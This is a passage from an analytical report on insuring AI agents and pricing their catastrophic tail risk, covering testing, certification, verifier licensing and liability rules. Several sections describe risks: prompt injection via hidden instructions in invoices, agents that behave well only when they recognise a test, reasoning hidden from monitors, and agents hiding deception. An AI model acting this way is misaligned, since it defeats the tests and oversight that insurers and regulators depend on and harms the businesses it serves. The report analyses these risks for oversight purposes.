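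Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their study compares policies and does not produce real insurance rates. They also limit the method to agents with a defined role and restricted permissions, because an agent that can do anything does not build up a history of comparable tasks. They believe catastrophic risks need separate arrangements.

### Why guesses about the tail set the price

Experience is a poor guide to rare losses. If a shared failure has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is about a 90% chance of going ten years without one, compared with 99% if the annual chance is 0.1%. An insurer that has seen no failures in ten years therefore can't easily tell which probability is right, although the expected loss is ten times larger at 1% than at 0.1%.

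Even estimates for hurricanes, which people have recorded for much longer, can change quickly. Froot (1999), in *The Market for Catastrophe Risk*, studied hurricane cover bought by the American insurer USAA. Between 1997 and 1999, the estimated yearly loss fell from 0.63% to 0.44% of the sum insured, although USAA was insuring slightly more property. The estimate fell mainly because the modelling firm had revised its model. Froot wonders whether the firm would have made the same revisions if a major disaster had just occurred.

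Trout and colleagues are more optimistic, because by the 1970s nuclear insurers were pricing accidents accurately with very little data, using engineers and frequent inspections. The insurers' success is a good reason to examine AI agents closely, but a short record can confirm estimates only for accidents common enough to have happened in that time. AI models also change far faster than nuclear plants.

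Insurers charge extra when they do not trust the probabilities. In *Insurer Ambiguity and Market Failure*, Kunreuther, Hogarth and Meszaros (1993) asked actuaries, underwriters and reinsurers to price hypothetical risks. All three groups wanted higher premiums when the probability of a loss was ambiguous. By contrast, Froot notes that under standard economic theory only the best estimate of the probability should matter.

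But the extra charge can be sensible when one unknown probability applies to every policy, as it can with a new technology, because if the insurer underestimates it, every policy is underpriced. Suppose the insurer of the 1,000 deployers thinks there is a 90% chance that each deployer's yearly risk is 0.5%, and a 10% chance that it is 5.5%. The average is still 1% and the expected loss still $10 million, but if the higher figure is right, the insurer will face about 55 claims a year instead of ten. This uncertainty raises its 1-in-200-year loss from $19 million to about $67 million, and the premium from $10.7 million to $14.6 million, even though no accident causes another.

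The economist Martin Weitzman argued in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) that when we have limited data about how widely outcomes vary, we should give extreme outcomes more weight than any single well-behaved model would. The result is a *fat tail*, in which the probability of a loss falls slowly as its size grows. Weitzman showed that if people are sufficiently averse to ruin, the expected cost of a catastrophe may then have no upper limit, and any finite estimate depends on the largest loss the analyst chooses to include.

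A simple calculation shows why fat tails are so troublesome for pricing. Suppose an agent has a 1% yearly chance of causing a loss above $1 million. In one model, a loss ten times as large is ten times less likely; in the other, it is 100 times less likely. The table shows how much each range of losses adds to the expected loss:

| Part of the loss | Ten times less likely | 100 times less likely |
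|---|---|---|
| From $1 million to $10 million | $23,000 | $9,000 |
| From $10 million to $100 million | $23,000 | $900 |
| From $100 million to $1 billion | $23,000 | $90 |

An insurer covering the top range would want to charge at least $23,000 under one model and $90 under the other. It would need records of very large losses to know which model was right, and it has none for AI agents.

Weitzman's infinite costs do not apply directly to an insurer, because policy limits cap what it can owe. The 1,000 policies in the example cannot cost it more than $1 billion. Limits make the insurer's problem manageable by leaving losses above them to deployers, victims and governments, but they do not help it estimate how likely all 1,000 policies are to pay out together.

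### What catastrophe markets charge

Premiums for natural disaster cover can far exceed expected losses. In 1996, the California Earthquake Authority agreed to pay 6.3 times the expected loss for cover from a subsidiary of Berkshire Hathaway. In 1997, USAA bought some of its hurricane cover through a catastrophe bond, whose buyers lose their money if the disaster happens. The buyers received 9.1 times the expected loss. Froot (2007) reports that the price of cover against a $50 billion US hurricane rose from 1.4 to 6 times the expected loss after the hurricanes of 2005.

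The last column of this table applies the method from the 1,000-deployer example to these prices, assuming that investors set aside the whole sum insured:

| Cover | Expected loss (share of sum insured) | Price (share of sum insured) | Price ÷ expected loss | Implied yearly cost of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deployers, one shared cause | 1.0% | 8.9% | 8.9 | 8.0% |
| USAA hurricane cover, 1997 | 0.63% | 5.76% | 9.1 | 5.2% |
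| California earthquake cover, 1996 | 1.7% | 10.75% | 6.3 | 9.2% |
| US hurricane cover, 2005 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.4 | 1.0% |
| US hurricane cover, 2006 | 2.5% | 15% | 6 | 12.8% |

Cover for a rare disaster can be fairly priced even at a high multiple of the expected loss. The rarer the disaster, the smaller the expected loss, but investors still have to set aside the full payout. If capital costs 8%, cover for a disaster with a 5% yearly chance should cost about 2.5 times the expected loss, and cover for one with a 0.1% chance about 81 times. In Froot's data on more than 4,000 layers of reinsurance, the layers least likely to pay had the highest multiples. Insurers bought little cover for the largest disasters, although in theory they needed it most there.

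Capital for disasters costs more than the risk to investors seems to justify. Hurricanes have little to do with the stock market, so investors could each take a small share of the risk and should want almost no extra return. Yet prices seem to have been generous to those providing the capital. Investors tried to buy about three times as many USAA bonds as were on sale, and Berkshire Hathaway's market value rose by almost $300 million when it announced the California deal. Froot (2001) concludes that the best explanations are restricted supplies of capital and the market power of reinsurers. Froot and O'Connell explain that a large disaster makes the shortage worse because it uses up reinsurers' capital and can increase demand for cover at the same time.

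A study of about 250 catastrophe bonds found that their long-run average price was 2.69 times the expected loss, according to StrategicRISK's *Market-based catastrophe risk price found to be 2.69 times the expected loss*. Prices are lower when capital is plentiful, as it has been in 2026. Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026) counts a record $11.3 billion of new catastrophe bonds in the second quarter, and AM Best's *Catastrophe Bond Market Growth Accelerates, As Loss Multipliers Compress* describes prices falling relative to expected losses.

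Cyber risk is the closest precedent for AI. The first cyber catastrophe bonds paid investors much more than property bonds with similar expected losses, which suggests that investors wanted extra money for an unfamiliar risk. The credit rating agency AM Best thinks this extra return has shrunk but not disappeared, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. It expects the market for these bonds to grow only modestly because loss data are limited and risk models are still changing, as Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* reports. For AI agents, loss data are even more limited and risk models are even less settled.

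AI cover would also lack the main attraction of hurricane cover, which is that hurricane losses are largely unrelated to the stock market. Trout and colleagues warn that a major AI disaster could lead investors to pull out of AI companies suddenly. Anyone insuring such a disaster could then lose money on both the cover and their shares, so they would reasonably demand a higher return than for a hurricane of the same size and probability, even when capital is plentiful.

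## What can verification show, and who should pay for it?

An insurer can learn a lot from tests and monitoring about an AI agent's ordinary mistakes, but much less about a disaster that has never happened. Part of the problem is that ruling out a very rare failure takes an enormous number of tests. The rest of the problem depends on who does the checking and who pays for it.

### What each method reveals

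Suppose a deployer's agent pays 10 million supplier invoices a year. An insurer or regulator could examine it in six ways:

| Method | Example | What it reveals about frequency | What it reveals about severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance test | Give the agent 10,000 ordinary invoices | How often it fails at normal work | Little, unless a serious failure happens to occur |
| Adversarial test | Hide instructions in an invoice | Little, because the testers choose unusual cases | The worst failure the testers could cause |
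| Fault injection | Corrupt the supplier records that the agent relies on | How often safeguards catch a known fault | How far an error spreads |
| Audit | Check who can raise the payment limit | Only whether precautions exist | The largest loss the agent's permissions allow |
| Action logs | Reconstruct last year's payments | How many known failures occurred per payment | What past failures cost, and why they happened |
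| Live monitoring | Pause unusual payments | The current failure rate, minus what the monitor misses | How quickly someone can stop a loss |

An auditor can find a severe risk without testing the agent. Trout and colleagues describe a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading material from untrusted sources, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making major internal changes. The invoice agent has all three, because it reads suppliers' documents, sees bank details and sends money. A criminal who hid instructions in an invoice might get the agent to carry out an entire theft. An auditor can spot this risk from the agent's permissions, and the deployer can fix it by having a person release the payments. Insurers that rely on questionnaires may never learn of the risk, because policyholders often answer incorrectly, by mistake or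 on purpose.

The other methods also miss problems. An agent that refuses a harmful request at first may comply by the tenth attempt, so short adversarial tests can make it look safer than it is. Logs undercount failures because an agent that has gone wrong often keeps running and produces plausible results. Testers find less when a company restricts their access, so Trout and colleagues want insurers to offer lower premiums to companies that give testers more access.

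### How many clean tests are enough?

If an agent fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and the tests are independent, the chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

This is the *95% upper bound* on the failure rate. If the true rate were any higher, a run of n clean tests would have had less than a 5% chance of happening. The table applies the formula to the invoice agent:

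| Clean tests in a row | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 3 million | 1 in 1 million | 10 |
| 30 billion | 1 in 10 billion | 0.001 |

Even after 3 million clean tests, the agent could still fail ten times a year. That may be acceptable if each failure sends $500 to the wrong supplier, but not if each one empties the company's bank account. The deployer would need 30 billion clean tests, or 3,000 years of the agent's normal work, to show that the chance of a disaster is no more than 1 in 1,000 each year, as in the earlier example of the $2 billion loss.

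Testers can do much better if they know where the danger lies. Suppose only one invoice in 1,000 is large enough to cause a serious loss. Then 3,000 clean tests on large invoices are enough to show that serious failures affect fewer than one invoice in a million. If a separate approval system checks every large payment, testers can use fault injection to feed it 3,000 bad payments. If it catches them all, the bound on serious failures falls to about one in a billion, after only 6,000 tests in total. (The confidence is then about 90%, because both bounds have to hold.)

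This shortcut works only if the agent and the approval system fail independently. If both are AI models, they may share blind spots, as Catalini and colleagues warn, and the approval system may miss the same bad payments as the agent. The testers also have to know which tasks are dangerous, and before April 2026 PocketOS might not have counted its coding agent's routine work among them.

The formula has similar weaknesses. Three million tests made by rewording 1,000 invoices provide much less information than tests on three million different invoices. The count also restarts when the developer updates the model or the deployer changes the agent's permissions, because the old results describe a different system.

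### When an agent recognises a test

The 3/n bound also assumes that an agent behaves the same in tests as in real use. But a model that thinks it is being tested may be more careful than usual, or less. In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic's models mistook the real world for a test and behaved recklessly. A model that correctly recognises a test and behaves well only during it is a greater risk to an insurer.

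Suppose the invoice agent recognises 90% of its tests as tests and never fails those. Only the other 10% are evidence of how it behaves at work. Three million clean tests then count as only 300,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from one in a million to one in 100,000, or from ten failures a year to 100. If the agent recognises every test, the results give no upper bound, however many tests it passes.

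Nobody knows what fraction of tests a model recognises as tests. Testers can look for signs of this in its written reasoning, but AISI found that advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes those signs less reliable. A better approach is to build tests from real work and compare the results with what live monitoring finds. If the agent fails one test in 100,000 but gets one real payment in 10,000 wrong, the insurer should stop trusting the tests. This comparison works for common failures but not for a disaster that has never happened, because monitoring has no record of one to compare with the tests.

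### Certification in practice

The insurance company AIUC publishes a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. Limebear's *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice AI company ElevenLabs, lists 51 requirements on risks such as leaked data, false statements and unsafe use of tools. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks. A company seeking certification first fixes any gaps in its safeguards, and AIUC then tests the working system with thousands of simulated attacks modelled on real AI failures. An auditor reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate, which lasts a year. AIUC repeats the technical tests every quarter.

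AIUC-1's strongest feature is that an agent must reach set scores to pass. ISO 42001, a broader international standard for managing AI, requires companies to test reliability but sets no minimum level. Trout and colleagues compare the ISO approach to asking whether a car has brakes instead of measuring how quickly it stops. Three of them work for AIUC, a conflict of interest that the study discloses, and the other co-authors take no position on whether AIUC-1 is better than its rivals.

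ElevenLabs obtained insurance for its AI agents after they went through 5,835 tests in 14 categories of risk. According to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), the policy covers financial losses from false statements and leaked data, and traditional insurers back it. ElevenLabs' announcement quotes AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, as saying that leading insurers are confident in the approach. But it does not name the insurers or give the policy's limit or exclusions, so outsiders cannot tell how much loss the insurers have agreed to cover.

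The announcement does not give a pass rate either. Even if the agents passed all 5,835 tests, their true failure rate could be as high as about one in 1,900. For each of the 14 categories, which averaged 417 tests, it could be as high as about one in 140. The tests simulated attacks, so they also provide little evidence of how often the agents fail in ordinary calls. AIUC-1 also has no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying model or cloud computing, which are the most likely sources of a shared loss.

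The certificate may still be useful, because it can reveal missing safeguards and quarterly tests are a clear improvement on an annual questionnaire. ElevenLabs' customers start with up to 75% of the requirements met. One of them, the Italian property website Immobiliare.it, certified its own agent in four weeks, with less than two hours of engineering work to set up the tests. That could mean that ElevenLabs had already done most of the work, or that the standard is not very demanding.

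### Do certified agents cause fewer losses?

Certification should ultimately reduce losses, but ElevenLabs and Limebear offer only test results as evidence. There has been little time to collect better evidence, because AIUC introduced the standard in 2025 and the ElevenLabs policy dates from early 2026.

The closest evidence comes from cyber insurance. Trout and colleagues cite a survey of German businesses in which losses at insured companies rose by about 70% over four years, compared with 250% across the economy. They think insurers' security requirements and advice explain part of the difference. But companies that buy cyber insurance may already have been more careful. Trout and colleagues also acknowledge that scholars generally doubt cyber insurers improve security.

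A study of AI agents would have the same problem, because careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate. It would also need to be large. Suppose uncertified agents each have a 1% yearly chance of causing a claim, and certification halves it. In a year, 1,000 uncertified agents would be expected to cause ten claims and 1,000 certified agents five, a difference that could easily be luck. With 5,000 agents in each group, the expected totals would be 50 and 25, a difference much less likely to be luck. Insurers could collect that much data on everyday claims within a few years, but not on disasters.

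### Who should pay?

The simplest arrangement is for the audited firm to pay. The company that profits from the agent then bears the cost, and it can give the auditor the necessary access. But this also lets the firm choose its auditor, and an auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. AIUC has more complicated incentives because it writes the standard, runs the tests, accredits the auditors and arranges the insurance. It gains from every certificate in the short run, but the insurers behind its policies would lose money if it certified dangerous agents.

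Insurers have a better reason to look for problems, because they pay when an agent fails, but they care mainly about the losses they have agreed to cover. In the earlier example of the $400,000 check, an insurer that had sold the deployer $50 million of cover would save only $25,000 a year, the same as the deployer. They would not buy the check, either separately or together. An insurer with low policy limits therefore has almost as little interest in tail risk as the firm it insures.

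Insurers also compete, so each may keep useful information to itself. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that insurers have sometimes helped policyholders hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits.

An industry body can overcome some of this by sharing costs. Property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 because new electrical equipment was a fire hazard. UL wrote safety standards, tested products and certified those that passed. No law required its mark, but insurers, retailers and wholesale buyers came to expect it, and building codes later required certified products for some uses. Insurers no longer fund UL, but its mark is still widely accepted.

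UL's record is encouraging but hard to measure. In 1996, it introduced a standard for devices that cut the power when a circuit produces dangerous sparks. Government engineers estimated that these devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires, and the US electrical code began requiring them in 1999. Home fires involving electrical failure fell 27%, from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other changes over those years may account for some of the drop. UL also had two advantages that a tester of AI agents lacks. An appliance stays the same after it passes a test, and fires are common enough to show whether a standard works.

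In anaesthesia, the Closed Claims Project pooled malpractice claims from different insurers and used them to work out how doctors could prevent injuries. Trout and colleagues credit it with helping to sharply reduce deaths while making insurance easier to obtain. Claims files are a good source for learning why patients were harmed, but they can't be used to calculate how often anaesthesia fails because they omit the operations that went well.

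An industry body is biased too, because its members may prefer standards that are cheap to meet. It also depends on voluntary contributions, unless a compulsory levy makes everyone pay. If each test costs ten cents, a regulator could run 3 million tests once on a model that 100 deployers use, at a cost of $300,000, and charge each deployer $3,000. The regulator would choose the testers, so deployers couldn't shop around for a lenient one. Companies would still have a reason to lobby for a low levy and lenient tests.

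The state could instead pay for the tests from general taxation. It has more reason than an insurer to care about losses above policy limits, but its budget is limited and it may lack expertise. CSIS acknowledges that it is uncomfortable to let private insurers, who do not answer to voters, set public safety standards. But it argues that detailed federal laws have often failed to pass or were out of date by the time they passed.

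Those who benefit from verification should probably pay for it. Tests of a widely used model help every deployer that relies on it, so a levy is a sensible way to fund them. Tests of one deployer's permissions and safeguards help few other companies, so that deployer should pay for them, preferably without choosing its own examiner.

### Learning from near misses

CSIS wants the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to run a database of AI incidents modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from across the industry and protects the privacy of those who file them. CSIS calls the database the cheapest of its four main proposals and says the other three depend on it. Trout and colleagues also want insurers to build a shared database, and governments to require reports of severe incidents, because few companies will voluntarily report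 a near miss that could damage their reputation.

Existing data on AI incidents has large gaps. Public databases rarely record what an incident cost. The EU's AI Act requires some companies to report serious incidents, but much of that information will go only to regulators. American insurers could legally pool their claims data, because federal law exempts this from the usual antitrust rules. According to Trout and colleagues, they hold back because they hope private data will let them set better prices than their rivals.

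Near misses are especially useful for estimating tail risk because they are much more common than disasters. Suppose the database records 200 cases a year in which an agent tries to do something disastrous and a final safeguard stops it. If tests show that the safeguard fails once in 1,000 attempts, the expected rate is one disaster every five years. This estimate can be made before any disaster happens. The database should include cases like AISI's test in which a volunteer refused an agent's malicious code. The estimate would be too low if companies reported only some of their near misses, and it would not cover dangers for which no safeguard exists.

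### Licensing the verifiers

Governments could also license *independent verification organisations* (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI systems against safety standards. CSIS favours this because it would let insurers judge risks that they currently cannot. Trout and colleagues recommend accrediting outside auditors. Four of them work at AVERI, an organisation concerned with AI auditing.

The main campaigner for IVOs is Fathom, an American non-profit. It argues that governments should set safety goals and leave the technical criteria to competing experts, who can keep up with the technology. Fathom says it is funded by philanthropists and takes no corporate donations. However, in its April analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a licensed verifier itself.

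Several states have acted on the idea:

| State | Measure | Status | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | SB 813 | The governor signed it on 9 September 2026 | The state must set criteria for IVOs by January 2028 |
| California | AB 1405 | The governor signed it on the same day | Auditors who check compliance with state AI law must register from January 2029 |
| Connecticut | HB 5222 | The legislature passed it in 2026 | A pilot with up to five IVOs runs from October 2027 to March 2031 |
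| Virginia | HB 797 and SB 384 | The governor approved HB 797 on 8 April 2026 | A state commission studies the idea |
| Ohio | HB 628 | A House committee heard testimony in March 2026 | It would create a voluntary scheme |

The Virginia date comes from FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026), and the account of the Ohio hearing comes from Citizen Portal's *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026).

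None of these measures requires an AI company to hire an IVO. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI would prefer mandatory assessments under federal law but considers California's laws a step in the right direction. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, expects the laws to eventually lead to more mandatory audits.

California's rules on independence address only part of the problem. The text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page allows an IVO to charge the company it assesses, but the fee cannot depend on the result, which rules out a bonus for a favourable report. The company could still choose a more lenient IVO the next year, although the state can suspend an IVO over conflicts of interest. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them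 from accepting one for 12 months afterwards.

Connecticut would give IVOs more freedom. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant proposes its own definition of acceptable risk and its own way of measuring it. The state can withdraw an IVO's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm the IVO claimed to prevent and the failure reveals a serious weakness in the IVO's methods. The state could learn from everyday harms which IVOs to trust, but it would learn which ones fail to prevent a catastrophe only after one had happened.

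### Should a certificate protect a company in court?

Companies may not volunteer for an expensive assessment unless they get something in return. Under the version of SB 813 that the California Senate Judiciary Committee examined, certification by a licensed body would have protected everyone from liability for injuries or property damage that the certified AI system caused, except in cases of intentional misconduct.

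If the deployer's agent had had a certificate and a court had treated the data as property, this would have prevented the 3,000 businesses whose data the faulty update erased from recovering any of their $1.5 billion in losses from the deployer or the developer, even if both had been careless.

Supporters, including a group of academics and civil society experts, argued that AI changes too quickly for conventional regulation and that the bill would encourage companies to meet up-to-date standards. According to the committee's analysis, however, immunity would remove the reason to keep looking for dangers after certification. A deployer might even prefer not to look, because evidence that it knew of a danger could help victims prove intentional misconduct. Certifiers competing for customers might also lower their standards, according to the analysis.

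The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, made perhaps the strongest objection. It argued that courts can already treat compliance with a good standard as evidence of reasonable care, so immunity would make the most difference when the standard was bad. The group's members earn their living from such lawsuits, but the point is sound. Business groups also opposed the bill, partly because they thought its terms were vague and gave industry too little say.

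The bill's author agreed to replace immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which victims could rebut with evidence. The bill still stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to return with a different form of legal protection. Under the law California eventually passed, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI.

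Connecticut's version is also modest. Courts can consider verification in victims' lawsuits over injury or property damage, but not in the state's own enforcement cases. A company loses this benefit if it acted recklessly, misled the verifier or failed to make a correction the verifier required.

These limits are sensible because a certificate is weakest as evidence about the largest losses, where immunity would be worth the most. A few thousand clean tests can be reasonable evidence that a company took care to prevent ordinary mistakes, but they cannot show that a billion-dollar failure was too unlikely to worry about. They are therefore a poor reason to make victims bear the cost of such a failure.

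Weaker protection may attract fewer companies, but verification has other benefits. Trout and colleagues expect the records from a good audit to help a company defend itself even when the certificate carries little legal weight. Customers and insurers may also ask for a certificate. Connecticut must evaluate its pilot by the end of 2028, and the evaluation should show whether these benefits are enough to make companies volunteer.

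## Which liability rules would make firms pay for tail risk?

Ordinary damages cannot make a company pay in full for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Lawyers and economists have proposed two main ways to address this. One is to charge the company earlier, after a smaller accident that it can still afford. The other is to require it to hold insurance or set aside its own money before it deploys an agent.

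### When lawsuits work better than safety rules

A government can control a dangerous activity by letting victims sue after an accident or by setting safety rules in advance. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay in full, whether it will be sued, and what each system costs to run.

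For AI agents, knowledge and running costs mostly favour lawsuits over regulation. Developers and deployers usually know their agents better than officials do. An official who ordered every deployer to buy the $400,000 check from the earlier example would waste money wherever the agents were harmless. Courts also examine a firm's conduct only after somebody has suffered harm. Shavell (2012) identifies this as a built-in cost advantage of negligence law over regulation. If an accident has a 1-in-1,000 chance of happening each year, yearly inspections would mean about 1,000 inspections for every lawsuit. But each lawsuit is expensive. Shavell cites a survey in which American victims received only 42% of what defendants paid, and much of the rest went to lawyers.

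The other two conditions favour regulation, because the $50 million deployer cannot pay for a $2 billion accident and victims who never learn of an intrusion will not sue. Neither problem is serious for a misdirected refund, so lawsuits are probably enough in that case. Shavell thinks activities with large hazards to health or the environment also need direct rules.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) finds that using both is generally better than using either alone. A regulator could require every deployer to limit what its agents can spend or delete, including deployers too poor to fear a lawsuit. Liability would then push richer firms to take precautions the regulator had not thought of. Schwartzstein and Shleifer show that regulation should sometimes replace lawsuits instead, because courts make mistakes and may deter an activity that benefits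 many people. Their result depends partly on the regulators' competence, which AI regulators have had little time to demonstrate.

### Charging for disasters that almost happened

Gabriel Weil, a law professor now at the University of Houston, wants to rely mainly on liability to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes combining strict liability with extra damages after accidents that could easily have been much worse.

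Weil thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases, as he explains in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the danger. A court would likewise ask whether a developer had tested its model properly, but not whether it should have released such a dangerous model at all. Under strict liability, the developer has to consider whether the release is worth the danger, because it will pay for the harm even if it was careful.

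American courts already impose strict liability for "abnormally dangerous" activities, such as blasting. Weil argues that they could add training and deploying unpredictable AI systems to that category, though he doesn't expect this soon. The rule also fits agents badly. According to Weil's *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, it covers uncommon activities that create a high risk of physical harm. Agents are becoming common and act mostly on data and money, so the 3,000 businesses in the faulty-update example might recover nothing under it. A new statute could cover agents and these kinds of losses without waiting for the courts.

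Even under strict liability, a court cannot collect money that a company does not have. Weil therefore proposes *punitive damages*, which courts add to ordinary compensation, usually to punish malice or recklessness. He would use them to make companies pay for catastrophes that could have happened but did not.

Suppose each deployment of an agent has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is $1 million per deployment, but no company could pay $1 trillion, so an ordinary lawsuit could not recover the full loss. Suppose also that one deployment in 100 leads to a smaller accident that reveals the danger. If courts add $100 million to the damages for each of these accidents, the developer expects to pay an extra $1 million per deployment, equal to the expected loss from the catastrophe. It would then be willing to spend up to $1 million per deployment to remove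 that risk.

Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives a formula for each victim's share of the extra damages:

S = N × (C_P ÷ C_T) × (E_P ÷ E_A)

N is the expected loss from catastrophes too large to compensate, which is $1 million in the example. C_P is the victim's ordinary compensation, and C_T is the total ordinary compensation that the developer should have expected to owe. If the smaller accident injures 100 people and costs each $100,000, the harm is $10 million. The accident happens once in 100 deployments, so C_T is $100,000. Each victim therefore receives $1 million in extra damages, for a total of $100 million.

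The last part of the formula measures how much preventing this kind of injury would also help to prevent a catastrophe. If precautions that halve the injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, E_P is 1. If they reduce that risk by only 10%, it is 0.2. E_A is the average for all the injuries the system might cause. An accident unrelated to catastrophic risk, such as an invented refund policy, would lead to no extra damages.

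Weil is inconsistent about C_T. He defines it as *expected* harm but later suggests that a jury could use the harm the system has actually done. In the example, this would raise C_T from $100,000 to $10 million and reduce the extra damages from $100 million to $1 million, so the developer would pay for only 1% of the risk.

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) has the same gap. Weil imagines an agent that deceives people into joining a risky drug trial and harms 100 of them. If releasing the agent also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk is $2 billion, so he awards each victim an extra $20 million. The $2 billion total is right only if such a release is certain to cause an accident that reveals the risk. If the chance of such an accident is one in 100, the extra awards would have to total $200 billion, which few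 if any companies could pay.

When juries use expected harm in the formula, a developer saves nothing by making the revealing accidents rarer without making a catastrophe less likely, for example by training its agents to hide their deception better. If the accidents became half as common, the extra damages for each would double to $200 million. But a developer that prevented them entirely would never pay the extra damages. Weil acknowledges that his proposal fails for catastrophes that give no warning, and nobody knows how many would come without one.

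### One liable party with compulsory insurance

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes rules based on nuclear law. Developers of the most advanced models would be strictly liable to third parties for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Only these developers would be liable, up to a cap, and they would have to insure that liability.

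Under exclusive liability, the victims in the faulty-update example would sue only the developer, so they would not have to prove which company was careless. This also helps insurers. If victims could sue the developer, the deployer and a cloud provider, all three would want cover for the same accident, and an insurer that covered all three might have to pay three times. With one liable party, insurers can put all their capacity into one policy.

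Trout places liability on the developer because it can usually prevent accidents most cheaply, especially when agents work without supervision. It is doubtful that this was true of the faulty update, where the deployer let the agent publish without human approval. If the deployer could never be liable, it would have less reason to require that approval. The developer could require it by contract, or the law could let the developer recover some of the damages from a careless deployer. Allowing such recovery would bring back some of the litigation Trout wants to avoid.

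Trout points out that bankruptcy already limits what any company pays. A liability limit well above a small developer's assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would therefore make that developer pay more than it does now. A company such as Alphabet might be able to pay damages above the limit, so it could gain from having one. Trout suggests that raising the limit far beyond about $200 billion would make developers less active but no more careful. Insurers would offer virtually no cover above about $50 billion, so private insurance could cover only the lower part of the liability.

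The law would also have to define a Critical AI Occurrence. Trout suggests using the size of the loss, the type of technical failure and whether it affected critical infrastructure. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over which "AI incidents" would qualify for insurance. The deployer could owe everything or nothing for the same accident, depending on how it is classified.

### Where Weil and Trout disagree

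Weil and Trout both support strict liability and compulsory insurance. They disagree about who should be liable. Weil would let victims sue every company whose own part in the accident was abnormally dangerous. But their main disagreement is about losses too large to insure.

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that the punitive damages Weil proposes may be unconstitutional, that accidents that reveal tail risk may be hard to find, and that courts' estimates of that risk would vary widely. A company facing such unpredictable awards might consider legal defense a safer investment than safeguards.

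Weil objects to limiting developers' liability because the public would bear any loss above the limit. He accepts that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, but says that nobody knows how to do the same for the most capable AI systems. He therefore wants developers to keep bearing the tail risk. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) defends the comparison with nuclear power as the closest available, while conceding that the sources and likelihood of AI catastrophes are less clear. That uncertainty supports Weil's point about regulation, but makes the punitive damages he proposes harder to calculate.

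For uninsurable losses, Trout would replace punitive damages with a compulsory fee that developers pay to the government before training a large model. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, the fee would be $1 million. A developer with $50 million could easily pay that, but could not pay $100 million in punitive damages after an accident. The fee would also apply to catastrophes that come without warning.

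The fee is hard to set. Trout would survey experts, including the developers, and reward honest answers. He suggests basing the fee on the computing power used for training, but models trained with the same amount can carry very different risks. Trout himself criticises American nuclear fees for a similar fault, because they depended on a plant's power output and gave operators little reason to run it more safely. Weil, who supports carbon taxes, makes a related argument against taxing AI, which is that AI models differ in the damage they do, while every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage.

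Weil's method would let courts learn from an accident before setting the price, and Trout's would make companies pay while they still had the money. Governments could combine the two by charging a modest fee in advance and adding damages if an accident showed that the fee had been too low.

### Who would have to hold what

Governments could also require companies to have money ready before an accident. The main options address different failures:

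| Requirement | Who must hold what | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Developers hold a liability policy of a set size | Firms ignore harm they could not pay for, or underestimate the risk |
| Guarantee scaled to autonomy | Deployers set aside money, or obtain a bank's promise to pay, according to what their agents can do alone | Firms give agents too much authority, or have no money left when victims sue |
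| Capital requirement | Developers or deployers keep a minimum amount of their own money | Firms with few assets have little to lose |
| Residual industry liability | Every developer stands ready to pay part of a loss that exhausts another's money | No single firm can pay, and nobody funds shared safety work |

The $400,000 check pays for itself under a capital requirement, but under an insurance requirement it does so only if the insurer can verify it. Suppose the deployer has to be able to pay $800 million. If it has to use its own money, the check saves it $400,000 a year, which just covers the cost of the check. If it can use insurance, it keeps its $50 million and buys about $750 million of cover for about $750,000 a year. If the insurer can verify the check, it will halve the premium, and the deployer again saves about $400,000. Otherwise the insurer will charge the same premium with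 or without the check, so the deployer saves less than $25,000 and does not buy it.

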